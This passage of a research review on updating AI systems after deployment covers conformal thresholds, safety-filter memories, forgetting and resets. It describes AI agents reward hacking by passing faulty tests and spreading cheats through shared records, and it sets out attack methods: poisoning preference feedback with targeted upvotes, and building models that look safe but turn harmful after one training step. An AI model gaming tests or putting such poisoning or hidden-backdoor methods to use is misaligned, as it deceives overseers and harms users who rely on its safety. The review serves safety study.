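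*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model at Meta, each trained on data that included conversations with earlier versions. Meta trained mainly on paid annotators' preferences, because users' reactions were too noisy even after heavy filtering, and used predicted reactions only to help select training examples. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. In the live test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The company now treats a large gap between the two reward models' win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

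Here batching made the distortion easier to see, because it produced a finished candidate that the two reward models could score differently. Their scores could differ only because they had been trained on different data. Two reward models trained on the same logs would probably have made the same mistake. The live test measured engagement, so a model that manipulated people into chatting more would have passed as an improvement.

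### Poisoned feedback

The susceptible users in these simulations meant no harm, but attackers can give misleading feedback on purpose, so that an update meant for everyone teaches the model what the attackers want. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker can do with only an ordinary user's ability to write prompts and vote responses up or down. The attacker can't write the responses that go into training, but the model's responses vary, so the attacker can choose to upvote only those that contain the desired falsehood.

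They trained models with about seven billion parameters on 2,000 rated responses, 200 of which came from the attacker and were about imaginary things, such as an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so it would have passed a gate that checked only general ability.

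Adding more honest feedback gave little protection. In a test with fake financial news, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when 100 malicious votes were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, compared with 34% without an attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest votes on other subjects push the weights in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the malicious ones. If that is right, the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the votes on the targeted subject. If only five honest users vote on that subject, 100 malicious votes make up 1% of the whole log but 95% of the votes on the subject.

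Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the danger. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented facts, the models mostly answered from their earlier training. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of the answers were false. Insecure code was much easier to plant. With 200 malicious ratings, 60% of open-ended solutions contained the flaw, perhaps because the model had already learned the insecure pattern and the ratings only had to make it more likely. The training method also matters, although Hillel and colleagues call the effect under DPO comparable to that of their main method. They report 11% for DPO, far below the main method's 51%.

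Collecting feedback into a monthly batch delays the damage from an attack and gives the developer time to look for patterns that wouldn't be visible within a single hour, such as many similar prompts from new accounts. It also makes the attacker wait for a release to find out whether the attack worked. But it doesn't dilute the attack, since the batch contains every malicious vote that 30 daily updates would have received.

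Every defense has a cost:

- A limit on votes per account forces an attacker to run more accounts, but it also discards feedback from the heaviest users, who may know the product best.
- Removing near-duplicate prompts thins out a repetitive attack. Nie and colleagues do this to keep their data varied, and they also limit any one chat character to 3% of the data. The same step thins out a genuine complaint that many users make in similar words.
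- Automated filters miss a lot. Han and colleagues tried to filter out feedback that punished the chatbot for proper refusals, saw only marginal improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead.
- Paid annotators are harder to infiltrate than a public voting button, but they are slower and more expensive, and they can't tell whether an answer solved the user's problem.

Public evidence doesn't establish that Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a famous example of a system corrupted by its users, learned anything from them. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In an apology quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Microsoft vice president Peter Lee wrote that the company had built filters and stress-tested the bot before release. Lee blamed a coordinated attack that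 exploited a vulnerability but, as PCWorld noted, didn't explain how it worked. Many people believed that the request "repeat after me" made Tay both echo a phrase and add it to its vocabulary. Echoing requires no learning, so a frozen model with the same feature would have posted the same words. Tay's website said that it became smarter the more a person chatted with it, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported, but that describes personalization and doesn't show that one user's chats changed what Tay told everyone else. Tay is therefore weak evidence against online updates, and batching updates would not have stopped the echoes.

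### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can pass on bad behavior without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which was marked as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

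The weights stayed fixed and only the context changed, so neither freezing a model nor retraining it in batches protects against this kind of spread.

Catching a cheat only partly deterred later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest agent worked well only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no label, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid interprets this as evidence that agents treat acceptance as permission. The cheating that followed rejections suggests that agents also learned how to cheat from the record, which showed them code that passed a test they couldn't pass honestly.

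How long the effect lasts depends on how much context carries over. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so clearing the context removed most of the difference.

Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. That study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), began with agents that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Their cheats spread to other agents through code, shared memory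 and written plans, and small open models passed them to stronger closed ones. On hard tasks, the cheating could intensify after the original cheater had left, because the justifications in the code became more persuasive as agents passed it on.

The danger grows if a company trains its next model on work that the current agents got accepted. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks, 50 of which have a faulty test, and honestly pass 60% of the other 950. If a third of the agents cheat on the faulty tasks, about 17 of the 587 accepted solutions are cheats, or 3%. If cheating spreads to 94% of the agents, the share rises to 8%. Because the faulty tests reject every correct solution, all the accepted solutions to those 50 tasks are cheats, and training on them teaches the model only how to cheat on such tasks.

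Nobody has established how much lasting harm such data does. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set or a shared memory causes lasting misbehavior. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning against an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers, suggests that the starting proportion of hacks among accepted answers matters. If the checker accepts a share p of all answers and a share q of those are hacks, then p(1 − q) of all answers are correct, so correctness can fall while acceptance rises if q grows. This happened throughout training when half of the accepted answers were hacks at the start, whereas acceptance and correctness both rose when a tenth were.

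Offline batches give the developer time between accepting work and training on it to run tests that the agents never saw. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes these hidden tests. This requires a second set of tests and delays every acceptance. It also works only if the hidden tests are right. If both sets come from the same faulty specification, correct code will fail both, and cheats that pass both will enter the batch looking more reliable than if they had passed only one.

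## Updates confined to a threshold, a memory or a written rule

A developer who can't fully trust live feedback can limit what it changes. If the feedback can only adjust one number or add sentences to a file, the tested model stays the same. How much protection this gives depends on what the number or sentences control.

### One number that corrects itself

A prediction set is a range or list of outcomes that should contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Suppose a model predicts 50,000 votes for a candidate in a county, and 90% of its past predictions were off by less than 4,000. The prediction set is then 46,000 to 54,000. Using past errors this way is called conformal prediction, and it works when new cases resemble the old ones. Under drift, past errors no longer reliably indicate the size of new ones.

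Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for drift by adjusting a single number, α_t, after every outcome. When α_t is 0.1, the set is just wide enough to have covered 90% of recent cases. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows the next set. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t holds steady only if the sets miss one time in ten.

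The guarantee comes from adding up all the updates over T steps:

number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

The surplus of misses therefore depends only on how far α_t has moved, and α_t can't move far. If it falls below 0, the set includes every possible outcome, so the next outcome is a hit and α_t rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and α_t falls. It always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

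|average error − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

If α_1 is also 0.1, then over 10,000 steps the right side is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, so the average error rate is within about 0.9 percentage points of its target. This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent picks. The limit is also usefully tighter on excess misses. Because α_t starts close to 0, there can be at most 11 more misses than the target of 1,000, but up to 91 fewer.

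Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of stock prices, with a target of 90% coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed threshold failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while coverage under the adaptive threshold stayed near 90%. They showed only four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed threshold clearly failed on them, so these results don't indicate how often a fixed threshold fails. They also replayed the 2020 US election count county by county, from the eastern time zone to Hawaii. Coverage under the fixed threshold dropped sharply when the count moved into a new time zone, while coverage under the adaptive threshold again stayed near the target.

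Developers have since applied the method to AI agents. *Green SARC* (2026) uses prediction sets to limit what agents spend. A threshold set on short conversations covered 98.8% of costs in long ones instead of the intended 90%, so the system turned down work it could have afforded. Adaptive updates brought coverage back to 90.0%. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) forecasts agents' scores. After a new release of the coding agent Windsurf, its intervals widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed again over 48 hours. In quiet periods they were 8% wider than fixed intervals, a small drawback given the faster response.

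### What the long-run average leaves open

An average over 10,000 steps can hide long bad periods. With the settings above, 800 hits in a row would raise α_t from 0.1 to 0.9, making the sets very narrow. 100 misses in a row would then bring α_t down to zero. The error rate over those 900 steps would be 11%, close to the target, even though every miss came in the last 100. Over only 100 steps, the formula guarantees almost nothing, because it allows the error rate to differ from the target by 91 percentage points.

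The average error rate can also meet its target when all the misses fall on one group. If a tenth of a lender's customers are self-employed, its prediction sets could fail for all of them and nobody else, and the overall error rate would be exactly 10%. The sets can also meet the target without being informative. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, point out that a forecaster could do so by listing every possible outcome 90% of the time and no outcome the other 10%. Their own method rules out this trick by tracking coverage separately for each group and each threshold. But the gap between a group's coverage and the target shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so coverage for a group with 100 cases can still be about ten points off.

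Adjusting the threshold doesn't repair a stale model either. It keeps the stated uncertainty accurate on average, but as the model's predictions get worse, its sets have to widen to keep the same coverage. In the stock test, Gibbs and Candès also refitted the forecasting model every day, which they recommend to keep the sets small.

The method also needs the true outcome after every step. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, studied what happens when some reports of hits and misses are wrong. The update holds the reported error rate at 10%, so if a share p of reports is flipped at random, the true error rate e has to satisfy

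e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p = 0.1.

When p is 5%, e is about 5.6%, so the sets are wider than they need to be. When p reaches 10%, e is zero, and the sets must include everything. Wang and colleagues also found that the sets grew as the noise increased in an image-recognition test. A set containing every label can't miss, so in one of their remedies the system ignores any report of a miss when the threshold is already that wide.

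Late outcomes can also make the threshold overshoot, according to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026), because the system issues several predictions before it sees the effect of an update. A lender that waits 12 months for outcomes would keep widening its prediction sets for a year after they were wide enough, because misses from the old, narrow sets would still be arriving.

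Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. The best step size depends on how fast the right value of α_t changes, which nobody knows in advance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several step sizes in parallel and favor those that have done best recently. This controls the error over shorter periods and lets the system react faster to an abrupt change.

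Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, explain why the original method keeps fluctuating even when the data are steady. After a million steps, a calibrated forecaster with a 10% error rate will typically be about √(0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000,000) = 300 misses above or below its target by chance. The adaptive threshold keeps the number of misses within 11 above or 91 below the target, however long it runs, so it constantly corrects for chance variation as if it were drift. They prove that a guarantee on the average error can tighten as fast as 1/√T, but no faster, without slowing improvement in accuracy on steady data. Their algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running total of misses is about to break the limit.

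### A memory around a frozen safety filter

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that learns without retraining. The filter is a language model that allows or refuses each action an AI agent proposes. Its weights stay fixed, and users' reports of its mistakes go into a memory that it consults. This lets it learn distinctions that a single number can't represent, such as that one company lets its staff share client details with the billing department and another doesn't.

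At the end of each day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules in plain English, such as that people in confidential jobs may still share public information. The system also groups similar past cases. If a group contains both actions to allow and actions to refuse, the system writes narrower rules about what separates them. For example, a narrower rule might allow mentioning that a friend attended a public lecture, but not if the lecture was a fringe event. For each new action, the system looks up at most two rules of each kind and adds them to the filter's prompt. If it finds none, the filter decides as it did before.

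A broad rule based on one report could be badly wrong, so each rule has to collect evidence before it is used. The system counts the reports that support the rule (s) and those that contradict it (c), then cautiously estimates the rule's accuracy as the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. Given only those counts, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being higher than this estimate. Raw accuracy would be 100% for both a rule with one supporting report and a rule with 50, if neither has been contradicted. The rule enters prompts only if the estimate is at least 0.55. One supporting report gives 0.22, four give 0.549, and five give 0.61, so an uncontradicted rule needs five.

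Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day, on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful requests to agents. Each evening, the system received a correction for every case it had misjudged. In some runs, some of these corrections were false. The table gives final macro-F1 scores on separate test cases. Macro-F1 weights "allow" and "refuse" decisions equally, and a perfect filter scores 1.

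| Method | All reports correct | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter, no memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Memory of similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Memory of broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules spread both good and bad lessons further than stored cases do. They score higher than stored cases when the reports are correct but slightly lower when 20% are false. LiSA's evidence requirement protects it against false reports; without it, the score with 20% false reports drops to 0.854. When the reports are correct, removing the requirement hardly matters (0.959), and removing the local rules lowers the score more (0.931).

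The five-report requirement is weaker than it sounds, because when the larger model writes a rule, the system counts every report from that day with the same answer as support, whatever the report was about. If the filter wrongly refused six harmless actions in one day and made no other mistakes, every "allow" rule written that evening would start with six supporting reports and could be used the next morning, even if only one of them was about its subject. The local rules have no evidence requirement, and two similar cases with opposite answers are enough to create one.

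The simulated reports were also easier to learn from than real ones would be. Every mistake produced a report, whereas in practice people complain when the filter blocks harmless work but may never find out that it let an agent leak their data. Reports would then push the memory towards permissive rules. LiSA can require more evidence for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show how well this works. The simulated false reports were also independent, but an attacker like the one Hillel and colleagues simulated would send false reports that all point the same way, and five of those could pass.

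### Rules an agent writes for itself

An agent can also learn from its own failures. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules, but software that the agents can't edit controls which rules are kept. An evaluator scores the agent's work after every turn. If the scores stall or fall, the agent is notified, reviews the record and writes a rule, such as "check the file path before any destructive action". The rule applies provisionally while the software tests it.

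Where possible, the software replays old sessions with the new rule in force. It uses up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two in which some part of the work had gone well. It keeps the rule if

- the score that prompted the rule rises by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failed session, and
- no score that it measures falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

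If replay isn't possible, the software monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. This trial is lenient because, without earlier data, the software sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so a single session without the failure is enough to pass. If the failure actually happens in half of all sessions, a useless rule passes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The trial also doesn't check whether the rule has made anything else worse. On one set of tasks, the software put every rule through this trial and rejected none.

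Across 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the software kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these, the rule fixed the failure that had prompted it but made something else worse. A system that checked only whether the rule fixed that failure would have kept all 211.

Some of those 211 rules may have been harmless, since agents don't act identically each time. With five sessions and four basic scores, each rule can undergo up to 20 comparisons. If chance alone produced a drop of 0.05 in 5% of comparisons, and these were independent, the test would reject 64% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often repeating a replay gives the same result. The test must also miss some real damage, because each replay includes at most two protected sessions.

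The agents completed slightly more tasks with the system than without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were statistically clear. On the larger of those two test sets, which had 166 tasks, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The experiment can't show that testing the rules caused the gains, because Tayebati and colleagues didn't run a version that kept every rule. The notices alone may have helped. The system also cost 72% more to run and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

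Rules that pass individually may still do harm together. In one run, the agent's advantage over the version without rules fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The agent may have had too much to read, or the rules may have conflicted. Of the four other runs with such data, one also trended downward, but it had only ten tasks. Among five runs, the chance of at least one result as extreme as the 0.033 decline is around 10%, so the evidence is only suggestive. A further check, which replays stored failures with all the rules in force, didn't catch the decline because it flags only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, and this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.

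### Readable updates can still change a lot

These systems differ in whether their updates are bounded and whether they are legible, two properties that people often confuse. An update is bounded if it can't take the system arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, and legible if a person can read what changed. Updates to an adaptive threshold are bounded and legible, and although they can make a prediction set too wide or too narrow, they can't change the prediction at the center. Unrestricted training on live feedback can move the weights a long way over many small steps, and nobody can read the result, so its updates are neither bounded nor legible.

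People can read written rules, but the rules' effects are only loosely limited. A frozen model can't gain an ability from a sentence if it has no trace of that ability already, and LiSA's limit of four rules per decision restricts how much new text can influence any one case. But a single sentence, such as an instruction to refuse every request from outside the company, can change thousands of decisions.

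People can also read a rule without being able to predict its effects. The 211 rejected rules were all in plain language, and the software found their side effects by running the agent. Reading also gets harder as rules accumulate. A person could check 70 rules in an afternoon, but those rules form 2,415 pairs, any of which might conflict. Readability is most useful for catching an obviously unacceptable rule, such as an instruction to hide failed tests. A reviewer can delete that rule before anyone measures its effects, which isn't possible with a change spread over billions of weights.

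Text is also easier to spread. Changed weights reach users only when the developer releases them, but any agent that can write to a shared memory can pass on a rule immediately. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats from their teammates' records even though their weights never changed. A shared memory also makes correction fast, because deleting an entry removes it for every agent that reads the memory, although copies in other agents' notes remain.

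Legible updates are therefore the better default for changes that affect safety, provided the developer controls who can write to the memory and tests all the rules together, not only each new one. The case for them is weaker when a skill is hard to put into words. Training the weights may then work better, despite the risk that the model forgets other things.

### What counts as undoing an update

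An update is reversible if the developer can make the system respond to inputs as it did before the update, apart from the usual variation between runs. Restoring the earlier files often helps, but it isn't always enough.

In the stock test, Gibbs and Candès refitted the model every day and calculated the sets from the latest 1,250 trading days, so an α_t of 0.1 now produces a different range from the one it produced last month. A developer could reset α_t to 0.1 in a moment, but would also need the old model and data window to restore the old behavior.

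With LiSA, a developer who discovers a false report can delete it, and the next evening's update will rebuild the local rules without it. But any broad rule that the larger model wrote with the report in its input will remain stored. The system records which reports were used for each rule, so the developer can find those rules and remove them too.

Rules that agents write for themselves are harder to undo one at a time, because each rule changes what the agent does next, which affects the failures it meets and the rules it writes later. If the tenth of 70 rules turns out harmful, deleting it leaves 60 later rules that the agent wrote under its influence, and the remaining 69 have never run together without it. Returning to a copy saved before the tenth rule avoids this but discards everything the agent has learned since. Neither option reverses the actions the agent has already taken.

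To check whether a reversal has worked, the developer has to run the restored system on stored cases and compare the results with those from before the update, which someone must have recorded at the time. By this test, weights have one advantage over text, because restoring a saved checkpoint brings back every parameter exactly and leaves no stray copies to find, as long as the system's memory and instructions are restored too. But restoring a checkpoint can't remove one bad lesson without also removing the good ones learned alongside it.

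## What weight updates can damage

A language model uses the same weights to solve equations, write code and refuse dangerous requests, so training it on one of these tasks can change how it does the others. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or restraints when a model trains on new data.

A short calculation shows when forgetting happens. A training step of size α moves the weights by −α∇L_new, where L_new is the loss on the new data. If the step is small, the loss on an old task changes by about

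ΔL_old ≈ −α ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

Training on a new task makes a policy worse at an old one when the gradients of the two tasks point in opposing directions. If they point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and performance on the old task improves. When developers mix in examples of the old task, training on them corrects the damage, which doesn't happen when the policy trains only on a stream of new examples.

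In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 on math problems and then on medical questions. The medical training lowered its accuracy on the math problems by 32.5 percentage points, to 44.1%.

### How harmless data erodes safety training

Safety training can be lost in the same way. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a company fine-tunes its model on whatever data a customer uploads. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only looked dangerous. They then trained it on 5,000 math problems, 5,000 film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 coding tasks. Afterward, they sent it harmful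 requests and had a second model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe. In the last column, 10% of the math data was harmful examples.

| Training method | Math | Film reviews | Code | Math with harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | Not reported |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
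| Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The four methods below ordinary fine-tuning come from research on continual learning. EWC estimates how important each weight is to the safety training and penalizes changes to the important ones. LwF penalizes changes in the model's internal representation of the new examples. A-GEM compares the new gradient with the gradient on stored safety examples and, if they conflict, removes the conflicting part of the new gradient. DER stores safety examples with the safe model's raw output scores, then replays the examples during training and penalizes any departure from those scores.

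DER worked best overall and needed only 250 stored examples for the math task. Cutting that to 50 raised the rate of unsafe answers in the poisoned test only from 2.3% to 3.5%. LwF's results in the table are nearly as good, but its rate jumped to 55.6% when 20% of the data was harmful, while DER's was 3.5%. The reported LwF rates with and without poisoning are also identical on all three tasks, which may be a copying error.

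With DER, the model solved 22.0% of the math problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. After the poisoned math training, it also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who tracked only refusals of harmful requests would miss this increase, so *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing fine-tuned models, reports refusals of harmless requests separately.

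A model whose safety training used only 10,000 examples may lose its safeguards more easily than a commercial one. Bach and colleagues took models that their developers had already made safe for release and trained them on four harmless datasets in a row: general instructions, math, medicine and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, harmful requests succeeded 36.7% of the time against Qwen 2.5 and 44.2% against Llama 3.1. In a separate test, the rates before this training were 2.1% and 3.2%. Part of the rise was intentional, because the researchers put the general instructions first to make the models refuse less.

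### Which examples do the damage

Bach and colleagues traced much of the damage to examples with large gradients, meaning those that change the weights most. They trained models on 3,000 of 15,000 general instructions, chosen in different ways. When Qwen 2.5 was trained on the examples with the largest gradients, harmful requests succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% for a random selection and 5.8% for examples with gradients near the median.

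The large-gradient examples had harmless content, and many were questions with very short answers, where the model would normally have written several sentences. Bach and colleagues think that such examples push the model back towards its behavior before safety training, when it had learned only to continue text from the internet. Training on them did move the model's outputs closer to those of the original pretrained model. The evidence about the direction of the gradients is weaker, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. The film reviews in Alssum and colleagues' experiment don't fit the explanation well either, because they also had very short answers but did the least damage.

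Selecting examples with moderate gradients also lowered the average success rate of harmful requests over the four-dataset sequence, from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen 2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama 3.1. Random selection gave 31.1% and 31.9%, so training on less data explains only part of the improvement. The method adds 51% to the computation and can discard four-fifths of the examples, which is a serious loss if each one is a reaction from a real user. On Qwen3, it appears to have reduced learning as well as forgetting, since accuracy on the math problems peaked at about 70%, compared with about 77% under ordinary training.

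Safety can also erode gradually. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked a Qwen3 model's weights while it trained on 5,000 harmless instructions. The weights drifted further and further in a direction associated with unsafe answers, and the model became less safe.

All of this training took place offline, on fixed datasets, so the results are a warning about retraining on any schedule. They don't show that online updates erode safety faster. Offline retraining does let developers remove harmful examples and add safety examples before the model learns from the data, and it gives them time to test the result. An online system has to take its examples in the order users produce them, although it could still replay a few hundred stored safety examples with each update.

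The experiments also used models with at most eight billion parameters. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers forgetting less of a problem in large models because their greater capacity reduces interference between tasks. But Chan also mentions that someone turned OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss back into something like a raw pretrained model by training it on a small collection of web text.

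### Identical behavior, different reactions to an update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of a model's outputs before an update, however thorough, can't guarantee that the model will stay safe afterwards. This is because models with different weights can behave identically and still react differently to the same training.

Two models with identical outputs can change by very different amounts when trained on the same example. Suppose a model has two weights and its output for an input x is w₂ × w₁ × x. In version A both weights are 1, while in version B w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both versions return x for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Both versions then take one gradient descent step on a single example with input 1 and correct output 2, using a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. Each weight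 changes in proportion to the size of the other. In version A, both weights rise to 1.1, and the output becomes 1.21x. In version B, w₂ rises from 0.1 to 1.1 while w₁ barely changes, and the output becomes about 11x.

Large networks have far more room for such differences. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two successive linear layers, and A is any invertible matrix, replacing them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ leaves the network's outputs the same but changes how it responds to training. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, someone can choose A so that one training step on any given data, however harmless, makes the network produce a chosen forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers that A can hide grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

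They also built language models with this property by a different method. They trained each model to answer safely with its current weights but harmfully with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often a three-billion-parameter Llama model answered safely on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests.

| | Ordinary model | Constructed model |
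|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| After one step on the same 32 instructions | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| After one step on others from the same dataset | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| After one step on a different set of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| After one step on math problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Similar training hid dishonesty in one constructed Llama model and private information in another. After one weight update, the first model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2%, and the second revealed everything it had been trained to withhold.

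To test the effect of scale, Bakman and colleagues attached adapters of different sizes to the same Llama model and counted how many random sequences they could hide with each one until an update revealed them. The number grew roughly in line with adapter size. This supports the theorem's prediction about trainable parameters but is only indirect evidence that larger models can hide more, because every test used the same underlying model.

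Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such models. The ordinary Llama model was stable under every update in the table. An ordinary seven-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 85.2% to 78.6% on AdvBench after one step on math problems, but hardly changed on two other safety tests. Bakman and colleagues say that milder forms, in which problems appear after many harmless updates, may occur naturally, but they leave the question open. For now, the clearest danger is a deliberate attack, in which someone publishes a model that looks safe and a company downloads it and trains it further.

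The theorem limits what a developer can learn about a future version by testing the current one. Developers can still find the damage by testing the new version, since the constructed models badly failed ordinary safety tests after a single step. The result is a reason to test each version instead of approving a learning system once.

### What happens over long streams

The longest adaptation experiments come from image recognition. In test-time adaptation, a classifier updates itself on new, unlabeled images. It treats its more confident guesses as correct, so its mistakes become training data. Over a long stream, these mistakes can build up until it assigns nearly every image to a few categories, a failure called model collapse. In 2023, Press and colleagues found that RDumb, a crude remedy, beat more elaborate methods by restoring the original model at regular intervals, such as every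 1,000 steps.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the network when the clustering of its predictions in a few categories rises above its long-run average, instead of at fixed intervals. Each reset restores only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin. It restores more layers when the clustering is worse. A penalty also pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier images back towards their past values.

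The tests used streams of photographs with slowly changing damage, such as fog or digital noise, at three levels of difficulty. The table shows average accuracy for two adaptation methods. ETA learns only from selected images, while ROID also keeps blending the current weights with the original ones.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
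| ETA, no resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, resets at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, resets at fixed intervals | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

On the hard streams, ETA without resets did worse than a model that did not adapt. Resets at fixed intervals prevented this but sometimes discarded useful learning. When the duration of each kind of input corruption varied at random, fixed-interval resets lowered ROID's accuracy on a hard stream from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%.

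*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also uses a drift detector to trigger resets. Over nine streams of a million images each, average accuracy rose from 41.6% with resets on a fixed schedule to 44.2%. Most of the gain came from the fastest-changing streams. Full resets worked better than moving all the weights part of the way back, whereas Lim and colleagues did better by restoring some layers completely and leaving others alone. Mishra seems to have chosen the detector's threshold on the streams used for the main results, so 44.2% may be slightly too high.

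Detectors may do better here than in Dasari's simulations because a false alarm does almost no harm when the system only has to restore a stored copy. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold, which allowed more false alarms.

These results are strong evidence that a system learning from its own guesses needs a way to return to a trusted version. They are weaker evidence about systems such as Tab and Composer, which get some outside correction because they learn from people's reactions. A reset would also restore a language model's original safety training, but neither study tested language models. If the world has changed permanently, each reset returns the policy to an outdated version, and users have to put up with its errors while it learns again.

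### Do evaluations expire?

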